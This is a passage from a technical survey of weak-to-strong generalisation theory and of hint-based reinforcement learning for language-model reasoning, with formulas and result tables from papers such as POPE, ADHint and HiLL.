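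The theorem requires no assumptions about the teacher but two about the student. The first is that the set of models the student can reach is convex, meaning that it includes any mixture of two models in the set. The student can then move in a straight line towards the truth. If the angle at the student were less than 90 degrees, a small step along that line would also bring it closer to the teacher, so it would not yet be at its best fit to the teacher. The angle is therefore at least 90 degrees, which gives the inequality. Final layers that take weighted sums of fixed features form a convex set. Without convexity, the student can do much worse than its teacher. If it could reach only (1, 0) and (0, 0.4), it would end up at the second, which is closer to the teacher (0.40 against 0.52) but has an error of 1.16.

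The other assumption is that the student can represent the true function. If it can only come close, or sees only a limited number of labels, the bound gains correction terms. This assumption matters because disagreeing with the teacher does not by itself mean the student has improved. When Charikar and colleagues let the better network teach, the misfit measured how much worse the student was than its teacher. The larger network is not always the better one. With little pretraining data, an eight-layer network learned worse features than a two-layer one, so the larger network became the weak model and the smaller one the strong model.

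They also tested the result on real molecules, using a pretrained chemistry model as the student and much smaller models as teachers. The gain followed the misfit closely. This suggests comparing students of different teachers and choosing the one with the lowest teacher error minus misfit. On a dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fat, this rule picked the best of eight students. However, that student's error was 1.07, above the maximum of 0.90 that the inequality gives without its correction terms. The rule also requires some correct labels to measure the teacher's true error.

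*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the inequality to classification, with cross-entropy as the error and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{teacher})$ as the misfit. The result requires the student to minimise this reverse KL, whereas standard training on a teacher's labels minimises forward KL. The student must also be a mixture of $k$ final layers, and the inequality then holds up to an error term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{k}$.

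With 100 final layers on models from the GPT-2 family, the students had a lower test loss than their teacher on all four text datasets. Larger students disagreed more with the teacher and had lower losses. But the gain was consistently smaller than the misfit. The theorem would rule this out, up to its error term, if the students could express the truth. They could not, since even students trained on correct labels kept a noticeable loss. When Mulgund and Pabbaraju measured both models against the best student they could train, gain and misfit matched more closely.

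These theorems explain the gain by what the student cannot express. A large neural network with all its parameters trainable can fit almost any set of labels, so if it doesn't copy its teacher, the reason must be how it trains.

### Regularising more than the teacher did

Regularisation pushes a model towards simpler solutions. Ridge regression, for example, fits a linear model with a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of its squared coefficients, which shrinks them towards zero. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a ridge teacher trained on noisy but otherwise correct labels and a ridge student trained on the teacher's predictions for new inputs.

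Suppose the squares of the true coefficients add up to 1, and noise has given the teacher errors whose squares add up to 0.5. With plenty of labels from the teacher and $\lambda = 0.5$, the student learns the teacher's coefficients divided by 1.5. This shrinks both the true coefficients and the teacher's errors by a third. Shrinking the true coefficients adds (1/3)² = 0.11 to the student's squared error, while shrinking the teacher's errors reduces their contribution from 0.5 to (2/3)² × 0.5 = 0.22. The student's total squared error is therefore 0.33, compared with 0.5 for the teacher.

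Adjusting the student's penalty can make it outperform its teacher only if the teacher's penalty was too small. The best penalty for the teacher is the noise variance multiplied by the number of coefficients per labelled example. Moniri and Hassani proved that if the teacher's penalty is at or above this level, the student can never do better, whatever its own penalty. If the teacher's penalty is lower, a student with more examples than coefficients improves on the teacher with any sufficiently small penalty. A student with fewer examples than coefficients needs a penalty within a certain range, and in some cases no penalty helps. The gain comes from correcting for the teacher's poorly chosen penalty, so anyone able to tune the teacher properly could get the same gain without a student.

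A student can do better than a perfectly tuned ridge teacher if it puts a smaller penalty on the coefficients that matter for the task than on the others. Moniri and Hassani suggest that a better architecture or better pretraining could give a student this advantage.

### Stopping before the student matches the teacher

A student can also outperform its teacher through size alone, without any pretraining. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu et al., 2025) studies two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so training changes only the second. The teacher has few units and performs as well as its size allows. The student has many more units, trains on the teacher's outputs, and stops before it matches them.

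Stopping early helps because the student learns some patterns much faster than others. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, use the same set-up and split the teacher's output into components. After training for a time $t$, the student has learned a fraction

$$1 - e^{-\psi_i t}$$

of component $i$, where $\psi_i$ is the speed at which it learns that component. With speeds of 1 and 0.01, the student has learned 99.3 percent of the fast component at $t = 5$ but only 4.9 percent of the slow one. By $t = 500$ it has learned 99.3 percent of the slow one too. If the truth lies in the fast component and most of the teacher's errors lie in slow ones, 5 is a good time to stop and 500 is far too late. A student that never stops reproduces the teacher exactly.

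Even stopping training at the ideal time leaves some error. Suppose the true function has size 1 and the teacher's error is 0.1. Because the teacher is the best possible for its size, its output contains 90 percent of the true function. The missing tenth contributes 0.1² = 0.01 to the error, and spurious patterns contribute the remaining 0.09. Early stopping can remove the spurious patterns, but the student cannot recover the missing tenth from labels that do not contain it.

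More generally, the student's error is at least the square of the teacher's. If the teacher's error is 0.1, the student can reduce it at most tenfold, to 0.01. If the teacher's error is 0.5, the student can at most halve it, to 0.25. Oliveira and Paquette showed that a student that stops training at the right time gets within a constant factor of this limit when it learns all components of the true function at the same speed. Their proof assumes that the random features behave like Gaussian ones. If the student learns some components faster than others, no single stopping time suits them all, and the student may fall well short of the limit.

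### Too few labels to copy the teacher

All the students so far had some advantage, such as a larger network or a better penalty. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) asked in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* whether a student needs one. Their teacher and student are linear models with $p$ coefficients each. Both train by the same rule until they fit their labels perfectly, without a penalty or early stopping. The teacher learns from noisy labels, and the student learns from the teacher's predictions on $m$ new inputs.

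If $m$ is at least $p$, the labels determine every coefficient and the student is an exact copy. If $m$ is smaller, many sets of coefficients fit perfectly, and the training rule picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. The result is

$$\beta_{\text{student}} = P\,\beta_{\text{teacher}}$$

where $P$ keeps the part of the teacher's coefficients that lies in the $m$ directions spanned by the student's inputs and discards the rest. The student loses some of what the teacher knows and some of the teacher's noise. In the data that Zeinalpour and Najafi consider, the inputs vary a lot in a few directions and very little in most others. The student tends to keep the directions with large variation, and it comes out ahead if it discards more noise than knowledge.

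In a simulation with 400 coefficients, the student did worse than its teacher when it had fewer than about 17 labels, and better when it had more. When the labels were noisier and the variation was concentrated in fewer directions, the student beat its teacher with one or two labels, did worse with about 3 to 29, and did better again with more.

They then gave the student more features than the teacher, so that either labels or features could be scarce. Whichever is scarcer filters out the teacher's errors, and the student needs an intermediate amount of it to outperform the teacher. If labels are scarcer, adding too many ends the student's advantage. If features are scarcer and the student has the right number of them, more labels only help. With plenty of both, the student copies the teacher. So the theory gives no general answer to whether a trainer should collect more labels from a weak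 teacher.

### How much a student can gain

In many learning problems, the error falls roughly as $n^{-\gamma}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. A student could have a lower error than its teacher at every $n$ and still improve at the same rate. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed that a student that learns only from its teacher can also have a larger exponent $\gamma$ than the teacher, so its error falls faster as $n$ grows. In this result, $n$ is the number of true, though noisy, labels available to the teacher.

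In the most extreme case, the teacher's penalty is so badly chosen that the teacher's error does not fall as the number of true labels, $n$, grows. A student with the right penalty and size can still reach the minimax rate, the best that any method can guarantee for problems of this kind. With one choice of parameters, the student's error falls as $n^{-2/3}$, so ten times as many true labels cut it by a factor of about 4.6 but don't change the teacher's error.

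The extra labels evidently contained useful information that the teacher passed on but could not use well. But the best exponent is the same for both models, so no student can scale better than an optimally tuned teacher. With unlimited labels from the teacher, the student can improve the exponent only if it has fewer features than the teacher, and such a student would not usually be called strong.

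*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) studies a teacher classifier whose labels become almost as uninformative as coin flips as the problem grows. The student has more parameters than training examples. In benign overfitting, such a model fits every training label, including the wrong ones, and still predicts well on new inputs, because it absorbs the errors in directions that hardly affect its other predictions.

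Nearly random labels can be useful in large numbers. If a teacher is right 51 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent, 40,000 labels will contain about 20,400 correct ones. Coin flips would give 20,000, with a standard deviation of 100, so the excess is easy to detect. Wu and Sahai proved that, as the problem grows, their student either generalises successfully or guesses at random like its teacher. The result assumes Gaussian inputs that vary strongly in a few directions, and a student whose features suit the task better than the teacher's.

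### Would a strong enough student learn the errors too?

The misfit, early-stopping and bottleneck results all show that a student becomes a copy of its teacher if it can express the teacher's errors, has enough labels and trains for long enough. This supports the objection that a stronger student is also better at learning a weak teacher's mistakes. Human mistakes follow patterns, so a very capable model could learn to predict what its supervisors would say instead of what is true.

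One reply is that copying someone's mistakes exactly takes more ability than making them. The LessWrong forum essay *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* compares this to video game emulators, which need much more powerful hardware than the consoles they imitate. A student may therefore have to be far stronger than its teacher before it is certain to learn the teacher's errors. This is reassuring for students slightly stronger than their teachers, but less so for superhuman students, which may be far enough ahead to copy the errors exactly.

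The essay also points out that a student may treat errors it cannot predict as random noise, like typos in a textbook, and reproduce them at the same rate. The harm depends on how the student answers. If the teacher gets 30 percent of similar questions wrong at random, a student that samples answers from its learned probabilities will also get about 30 percent wrong, while one that always gives its most probable answer will get nearly all of them right. Both students will still reproduce the teacher's systematic errors.

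Trainers can also keep the student from becoming a copy of the teacher by stopping early, adding a penalty or limiting the labels. In the theorems, the right settings for these methods depend on facts about the truth. The right stopping time depends on how quickly the student learns the true function, and the right number of labels depends on the noise in the teacher's training data. Trainers would normally find these settings by testing the student against correct answers, but the supervisors of a more capable model would lack those answers.

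The most promising reply draws on Burns and colleagues' argument that pretraining may make the truth easier for the student to learn than the teacher's errors. But some errors are also easy to learn. In the two-question example, the student kept the teacher's answer of 0.6 to the first question because the student's features could express that answer as easily as the correct one. If human supervisors share a simple, consistent bias, none of the mechanisms above would remove it unless something in the student already worked against it.

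### From simple models to large pretrained ones

Almost all of these results concern models that train only a final layer on fixed features, but they may partly apply to language models too. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which also studies linear regression, cites work by Malladi and colleagues showing that fine-tuning a language model behaves approximately like regression on fixed features. In its own analysis, a strong student filters out noise left over from the teacher's training, much as in the early-stopping results. However, Moniri and Hassani point out that Burns and colleagues got substantially larger gains when training changed the student's features than when it changed only the final layer, and a theory of fixed features cannot account for this difference.

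The 2025 paper *From Linear to Nonlinear* studies how a small convolutional network learns from a linear one, treating scarce and abundant data separately. Oliveira and Paquette note that early stopping also helps in this setting when data is abundant. Moniri and Hassani's third mechanism comes closest to the case of a pretrained language model. The task has an easy part specific to it and a hard part shared with many other tasks. The teacher can learn only the easy part. A student that has already learned the hard part in pretraining can learn the easy part from the teacher and still retain the hard part, so it can perform the whole task. This is a mathematical version of Burns and colleagues' argument about pretraining, though the proof covers only two-layer networks whose first layer takes a single training step.

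The misfit inequality is the easiest of these results to apply to large models. It holds for any teacher and any pretrained network, as long as training changes only the final layer in the required way and the network's features come close to expressing the truth. Whatever the type of model, a student that agrees perfectly with a weak teacher gains nothing over it. There is also some evidence outside linear models that too many labels can do harm. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of distillation in which extra teacher labels eventually led language models to overfit to their teachers.

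The exact thresholds for penalties and label counts, the improved exponents and the two phases of benign overfitting have been proved only for linear or random-feature models. The same is true of the rule that the student's error cannot fall below the square of the teacher's. That rule may not hold for pretrained models, because it assumes that the student learns everything about the task from the teacher's labels, and a pretrained student may already have learned the part that the teacher left out.

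## Experiments that vary how much of the solution the student is shown

Most experiments with language models use a stronger teacher, or just a file of worked solutions, so the trainer can choose how much of each solution to reveal. Trainers usually reveal some of it to get the student past the learning cliff, since GRPO needs a group of attempts with both successes and failures. For a student that succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, give the chance that a group of $G$ attempts is mixed:

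$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

With eight attempts, the chance is 99 percent when $p$ is 0.5, 8 percent when $p$ is 0.01, and less than 1 percent when $p$ is 0.001. The student therefore learns least often from the problems it finds hardest.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University report in *POPE* that a student model with 4 billion parameters failed all 32 attempts at more than half the problems in a collection of 17,000. They tried several remedies that need no teacher, such as rewarding the student for more varied choices or training it directly for pass@n, but none made many more of the hard problems solvable. Adding easier problems to the training set made the results worse. In a test with two problems, a student took much longer to learn the hard one when it also practised an unrelated easy one. Training went mostly into the problem that was already earning rewards, an effect known as ray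 interference.

### Kickstarting

Researchers were helping students past this stage before anyone applied reinforcement learning to the reasoning of language models. Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on thirty tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. They added a copying term to the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{RL}} + \lambda_k\, H(\pi_{\text{teacher}}, \pi_{\text{student}})$$

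$H$ is the cross-entropy, which is the forward KL divergence plus an amount that depends only on the teacher. The trainers calculate it in the situations the student itself reaches. The weight $\lambda_k$ starts high and then falls, so the student mostly copies the teacher at first, and eventually only the reward matters. Trainers can set this schedule by hand, or they can train many students in parallel and replace the worse students' settings with those of the better ones.

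Students trained with kickstarting overtook their teachers. One student, taught by several task specialists, matched an agent trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps and finished 42 percent above it. Kickstarting withdraws the teacher gradually by lowering $\lambda_k$, whereas LOKI drops the teacher all at once. Lowering $\lambda_k$ has much the same effect as lowering β in the theory of learning from a better teacher.

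Kickstarting needs a teacher that can produce an action in any situation, but for a hard mathematics problem the trainer may have only one written solution. Hints use that solution by showing the student part of it, instead of adding a loss term that trains the student to copy the teacher.

### Continuing from the start of a solution

In POPE, published in January 2026, the Carnegie Mellon researchers began with problems that their student, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had failed in all 128 attempts. They cut each reference solution at evenly spaced points, gave the student the opening up to each cut, and kept the shortest opening that led to at least one correct answer. If no opening worked, they used a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution.

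During training, the student saw two versions of each problem in equal numbers, one with only the question and one that also included the opening and an instruction to study it and continue from where it stopped. GRPO rewarded correct answers in both versions, but adjusted the probabilities of only the text the student had written, not the opening.

The researchers compared POPE with reinforcement learning without hints and with two kinds of imitation. In one, the student copied whole reference solutions. In the other, it copied the openings that POPE uses, each followed by a correct ending the student had found earlier. The last two columns of the table show results on two school mathematics competitions.

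| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| Imitating whole solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 33.9 | 24.5 |
| Imitating openings with the student's own endings | 5.1 | 24.5 | 38.1 | 30.1 |
| Reinforcement learning without hints | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| POPE | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |

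Training the student to imitate whole solutions barely helped it solve the hard problems, even though it had trained on solutions to those same problems, and lowered its AIME score by 14 points. The researchers attribute this to the difference in style between human solutions and the student's own reasoning. A student that trained for long memorised the solutions, while one that stopped early couldn't write reliably in either style. Adding reinforcement learning after imitation solved hardly any more hard problems than reinforcement learning alone.

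The second kind of imitation used the same openings as POPE, so its lower scores come from how the student trained. The two training methods do not differ purely in copying versus practice, because reinforcement learning also gives the student many more attempts.

Reinforcement learning without hints raised pass@1 from 0.6 to 13.6 percent on problems chosen because the student kept failing them, a larger gain than the usual account of hard problems suggests. GRPO quickly reinforces a lucky success once one occurs. Hints added only two percentage points to pass@1 but almost ten to pass@16, so they mainly increased the number of problems the student could solve at least once in 16 attempts.

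Hints mattered far more when the training set also contained about a thousand easy problems. Pass@1 on the hard problems dropped to 2.2 percent without hints and was 14.0 percent with them. Real training sets usually mix easy and hard problems, so this result is probably the better argument for POPE.

Practice with an opening still helps the student after the opening is removed. The researchers' explanation is that a model that reasons at length goes back over the opening to restate and check it. Its hinted attempts therefore pass through situations close to ones it could reach alone, and what it learns there carries over. To test this, they told the student not to repeat, paraphrase or refer to the opening. The student then solved more problems with the hint but fewer without it, which suggests that the instruction made it learn less from the hint.

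### How much of the solution to reveal

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *ADHint*, varied the amount of help directly. Their student was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text, and it trained on 17,000 problems involving diagrams, charts and similar material. The hints were the openings of solutions written by larger models. The student first tried each problem eight times without help, and the trainers then revealed a share of the solution that depended on the result:

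$$\text{share revealed} = \text{cap} \times (1 - \text{success rate})$$

They also added a little random noise. With a cap of 20 percent, a problem the student failed every time came with about the first fifth of its solution, and one it solved half the time came with about the first tenth. The table gives the average score without hints on six benchmarks. A cap of 0 is ordinary GRPO.

| Cap on the share revealed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
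|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a single attempt | 56.5 | 58.6 | 58.0 | 56.2 |
| Average score over eight attempts | 57.2 | 59.2 | 56.8 | 57.2 |

Both measures were highest with a cap of 20 percent. On the second measure, the two higher caps were no better than giving no hints. At 20 percent, the student succeeded in 50 to 70 percent of its hinted attempts, a range where the formula for mixed groups gives nearly its highest values. With more help, the hinted problems became too easy.

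The peak is only about two points high, and Zhang and colleagues set the cap at 40 percent rather than 20 when they trained a different model on mathematics in text, and again for questions about medical images. Unlike POPE, their method makes the hint itself more probable, along with the student's continuation, when a hinted attempt succeeds, although it gives less weight to tokens unlike the student's own writing. A higher cap therefore means more copying as well as more help, and either could explain the decline.

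The share of the solution may also be the wrong thing to measure. In *KnowRL*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters between none and 90 percent of the reference solution to each problem in a sample. For most problems, accuracy stayed flat as the hint grew, jumped when the hint included a key step, and then changed little. Averaging over problems can hide these jumps. If the key step comes early in some solutions and late in others, average accuracy will rise steadily even though accuracy on hardly any single problem does.

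These measurements come from varying the length of the hint in the prompt, not from training a separate student on each length. They show how much help the model needs to answer correctly, which may differ from how much help it should have while it learns.

Yu and colleagues also broke solutions into "knowledge points", the theorems and principles a solution depends on. They tested the same model, still without training, on eight mathematics benchmarks.

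| Knowledge points in the prompt | Average number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.5 |
| All | 5.9 | 61.0 |
| A random few | 2.5 | 61.2 |
| A selected few | 2.6 | 63.9 |

A random selection did at least as well as the full list, so more than half of the information did not help. The result for the selected points is harder to interpret, because the researchers chose the points for each problem partly by measuring which combination gave the highest accuracy on that problem. The points also interact, so a trainer can't simply rank them by usefulness and drop those at the bottom. Sometimes removing any one of several points improved accuracy, but in 40 to 60 percent of such cases, removing them all together gave lower accuracy than the single removals did on average.

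When Yu and colleagues trained the model with selected points on the harder problems, its accuracy without hints rose from 60.5 to 70.1. It is hard to tell how much of this gain came from the hints, because JustRL, a model of the same size trained with a simple reinforcement-learning recipe, scored 68.6 on the same benchmarks.

*Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also looks for the steps that matter, but has a stronger model choose them. The stronger model divides each solution into pieces and rates each piece on its novelty, its difficulty and how much of the later reasoning depends on it. Usually one to three pieces stand out. The student is shown the most pieces on the hardest problems and none on the easiest. Three students with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters gained between 6 and 9 points on average across six mathematics benchmarks. These gains are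 measured from the students' scores before this training, so they include whatever reinforcement learning would have achieved without hints.

### When to start helping

Zhang and colleagues varied how early in training the student could receive hints. Their method, Scaf-GRPO, gives a hint only when every attempt at a problem has failed, and starts with the vaguest one. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B several times, each time making it work without hints for a different share of the training. The scores are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks.

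| Share of training before hints begin | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 40% | 100% (no hints) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 46.2 | 47.6 | 50.0 | 50.9 | 50.0 | 49.5 | 45.2 |

Offering hints from the first training step gave a relative 9.2 percent lower score than withholding them for the first 15 percent of training. Zhang and colleagues explain that many early failures have superficial causes, such as an unfamiliar answer format, which the student would soon overcome alone. If the student gets hints immediately, it learns to rely on them.

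The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the averages. Each score comes from one attempt per problem, and the average weights all seven benchmarks equally, though two have only 30 problems each. On those two, the student that waited solved eight more problems than the student that had hints from the start, which accounts for about four fifths of the difference in the average. Scores for the settings between 10 and 40 percent are too close to rank. A smaller student with 1.5 billion parameters also did better after waiting (41.5 against 38.7), which at least supports the direction of the effect.

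The same caution applies to the tests of what kind of advice to give. The full sequence from vague to specific scored 50.9, compared with 48.4 for going straight to concrete steps, 48.0 for leaving them out, and 47.7 for giving all the advice of one kind at once instead of a piece at a time. Taken at face value, these results favour starting with little help and keeping more specific help in reserve. However, Scaf-GRPO did no better than plain GRPO on mathematics in a comparison that Xia and colleagues reproduce from earlier work with other training data. It scored 21.5 against 21.9 with one student and 41.0 against 41.1 with another.

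### Fixed, scheduled and adaptive fading

Research on human tutoring has long dealt with the same trade-off. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* cites work on the "assistance dilemma", in which too little help leaves learners stuck and too much encourages shallow effort. Trainers of language models have tried three ways to manage this trade-off.

The simplest approach is to keep the hint fixed, as POPE does. The student sees the same opening of the solution for a given problem throughout training, but half of its practice is without a hint, which keeps it from depending on one.

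Other trainers reduce the help on a schedule. Fang and colleagues remove the least valuable remaining piece of help each time the student has seen a problem a set number of times, whether or not the student is succeeding. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) applies a schedule to rubrics, the checklists of criteria used to grade open-ended answers. The student sees some of the criteria while it writes, and fewer as training goes on. This rubric scaffolding extends hints to tasks without a single correct answer, such as giving medical advice.

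Adaptive methods respond to the student's results. Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization gives no hints on the first pass through the problems. Each later pass reveals one more segment of a solution if every attempt has just failed, or one fewer if any has succeeded. When the student makes $K$ attempts and each succeeds with probability $p$, the expected change in the number of segments is

$$2(1-p)^K - 1$$

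For eight attempts, this becomes negative once $p$ exceeds 8.3 percent, so the hints begin to shrink while the student still fails more than 90 percent of attempts.

The method also has an unusual step: if a hinted answer earns a higher reward than all the student's unaided attempts, the trainer removes the hint and trains the student to write that answer from the question alone. In a simplified model where strong hints always give the student a fair chance of success, the expected training time grows only with the logarithm of $1/p_0$, where $p_0$ is the student's initial chance of success without hints. Without hints, it grows at least in proportion to $1/p_0$. If $p_0$ falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, the expected time roughly doubles with hints and grows at least a thousandfold without them.

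There is little direct evidence about which kind of fading is best. In the ADHint experiments, Zhang and colleagues replaced their adaptive rule with a schedule that reduced the hints for every problem at the same time. The score on a single attempt fell from 58.6 to 57.6, and the average over eight attempts fell from 59.2 to 57.3. Such a schedule removes help from problems the student still can't start and continues to give help on problems the student has already mastered. In one run with this schedule, the student's word choices became sharply more random late in training.

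POPE did well without fading. The Carnegie Mellon researchers note that earlier experiments with models that write short answers needed repeated adjustments to the length of the hint. They think their own student could do without this because it revises its reasoning as it goes. If so, a fading schedule that helps one model may be unnecessary for another that reasons differently.

### Why there is no standard dose

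Experiments like these can find the best setting for one student on one set of problems, but they can't establish an amount of help that is safe in general. The 20 percent cap is a share of the solution's length, while the 15 percent wait is a share of the training time, so the two figures aren't even in the same units. The solutions used with the 20 percent cap averaged 3,100 tokens, so the cap allows about 620 tokens for a solution of average length, which is more than many complete solutions to school problems. The right amount of help also changes as the student improves.

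Nearly all the students had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and most worked on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Zhang and colleagues also tested ADHint on one model with 32 billion parameters, where it scored 68.1 and GRPO scored 66.7, but they did not repeat the comparison of caps at that size. Scores on familiar kinds of problems also don't show whether hints make a student worse at unfamiliar ones.

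### Measuring how much the student relies on a hint

A more general approach is to measure the effect of a hint on the student instead of its length. Xia and colleagues do this with a quantity they call hint reliance. Suppose the student, given a question $q$ and a hint $h$, writes a correct attempt $y$. The reliance of that attempt is

$$\rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid q, h) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid q)$$

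A value of 0 means the student would have been just as likely to write the attempt without the hint. A value of 3 means the hint made the attempt about twenty times as likely.

Averaged over correct attempts, reliance limits how far the student's success can fall when the hint disappears. Let $p_h$ be the probability of success with the hint and $p$ the probability without it. The probability of writing a particular correct attempt is the probability of being correct at all, multiplied by the probability of that attempt among the correct ones. Let $P_h$ and $P$ stand for the probabilities among correct attempts, with and without the hint. Then

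$$\rho(y) = \log\frac{p_h\,P_h(y)}{p\,P(y)} = \log\frac{p_h}{p} + \log\frac{P_h(y)}{P(y)}$$

Averaging over the correct attempts that the student writes with the hint turns the last term into a KL divergence:

$$\bar\rho = \log\frac{p_h}{p} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_h \,\|\, P)$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so $\bar\rho$ is at least $\log(p_h/p)$. Rearranging gives

$$p \ge p_h\, e^{-\bar\rho}$$

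If the student solves a problem 60 percent of the time with a hint and the average reliance is 0.5, it must solve the problem at least 36 percent of the time without the hint. If the average reliance is 3, that minimum drops to 3 percent. The true rate could be much higher, because the student may reach the answer in other ways without the hint.

The bound describes the student at a single moment and does not predict what training will do. If a student solves a problem alone once in a thousand attempts and with a hint half the time, the reliance must be at least log 500, or about 6.2, however well chosen the hint is. Reliance therefore has to start high on the hardest problems. It is more useful for comparing hints, since the trainer can calculate reliance from a few successful attempts even when the student succeeds alone too rarely to measure.

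Xia and colleagues built a training method called HiLL around this idea. A second model with 4 billion parameters receives the question, one of the student's failed attempts and the reference solution, and writes four candidate hints. It is trained alongside the student, with a higher reward for hints that lead to a mix of successes and failures, and a lower reward for hints that the successful attempts rely on heavily. The table shows the student's average accuracy on mathematics without hints.

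| Training | Llama, 3 billion parameters | Qwen, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without hints | 21.9 | 41.1 |
| Learned hints, no penalty for reliance | 23.7 | 42.7 |
| Learned hints with the penalty | 24.6 | 44.2 |

The penalty accounts for between a third and a half of the total gain. But each training step took 3.8 times as long as with GRPO for the smaller student and 2.6 times as long for the larger one, so some of the advantage might disappear if GRPO had the same computing time.

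In practice, the penalty uses average reliance per token, so that long attempts don't count as more dependent just for being long. The bound does not apply to this average. A 1,000-token attempt with a total reliance of 3 averages 0.003 per token, which would lower the reward for the hint by about 1 percent. But the same total cuts the guarantee to a twentieth of the hinted success rate.

The penalty changed the hints. One problem is to find the path traced by the intersection of two moving lines. Without the penalty, the hint was 108 words long, defined coordinates and specified which equations to write, and the student succeeded in 38 percent of its hinted attempts. With the penalty, the hint was 18 words long and suggested only expressing the intersection in terms of a parameter and then eliminating the parameter. The student succeeded in 13 percent of attempts with this hint, but it did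 far more of the work itself.

Shorter hints do not always reveal less. Another problem asks for the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid with parallel sides of 33 and 21 and other sides of 10 and 14. The hint written under the penalty contains the phrases "critical configuration", referring to the lengths, and "just above 25", referring to a result. The diagonal is exactly 25, so the hint nearly states the answer, although HiLL is supposed to reject hints that reveal it.

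## Experiments that test guided students on unfamiliar problems

The hint-reliance bound of Xia and colleagues applies only to the problem that came with the hint. A student might learn from a hint how to solve that problem without learning anything that helps with others.

### Five distances from a training problem

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, measured how far learning carries over in competitive programming, where a program either passes all its tests or fails. Their student was Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters. It trained on only 64 "seed" problems, which it could solve at least once in eight attempts but solved only 26 percent of the time on average. For each seed they prepared tests at five distances:

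| Distance | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same problem | Nothing | Cells in a maze two rows high turn to lava and back. After each change, can a girl still reach the exit? |
| New language | The program must be in C++, not Python | The same maze |
| New story | The description, but not the solution | A trolley on two parallel railway lines, where segments close and reopen |
| Same algorithm family | The problem and its solution | The fewest buses needed to travel between two cities |
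| Unrelated | Everything, except that it is still competitive programming | A randomly chosen problem |

One language model wrote the new stories. A second model solved each rewritten problem without seeing the original, and its program had to pass the original problem's tests.

A student that trains for longer usually improves on both the seeds and the other problems, so comparing finished students would mix up how much each had learned with how well its learning carried over to the other problems. Zhang and colleagues instead saved copies of each student throughout training and compared copies with the same recall, their term for the score on the seeds. The table shows the results at about 60 percent recall. Every score is pass@1, averaged over eight attempts at each problem.

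| Training | Step | Same problem | New language | New story | Same family | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| GRPO | 170 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| GRPO with pseudocode hints | 70 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| GRPO with key-idea hints | 60 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Imitating its own correct solutions | 250 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
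| Imitating reference solutions | 900 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Imitating another model's solutions | 400 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Self-distillation | 60 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

The problems also get harder with distance, so each score is best compared with the untrained model's score in the same column. Reinforcement learning improved on the untrained model at every distance. Imitating reference solutions helped with the new language, barely helped with new stories, and made the student slightly worse on other problems from the same family.

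When Zhang and colleagues asked for C++, 17.6 percent of the programs from the student that had imitated reference solutions failed to compile, compared with 5.5 percent from the student trained with reinforcement learning. Imitating Python solutions had apparently made the first student worse at C++. They also had a language model sort the failed attempts by cause. On the original problems, imitation cut the number of attempts using the wrong kind of algorithm from 116 to 62, and reinforcement learning cut it to 44. On the same problems with new stories, the untrained model made 177 such errors, the imitating student 172 and the reinforcement-learning student 125. This suggests that the imitating student had learned which algorithm to use mostly by recognising each problem's story.

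*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), a study of new combinations of familiar parts, gives a similar explanation. It found that reinforcement learning avoids copying combinations common in the training data.

### Faster learning with hints

The hinted students received either pseudocode (an outline of the program in plain language) or a sentence naming the key idea. They reached 60 percent recall in well under half the steps that GRPO took without hints, and did about as well as the unhinted students on new languages and stories. On the two farthest levels they did worse, by 10 or 11 points on problems from the same algorithm family and by 6 to 8 points on unrelated problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a hint makes successful attempts easier to find but ties what the student learns to the hinted problem.

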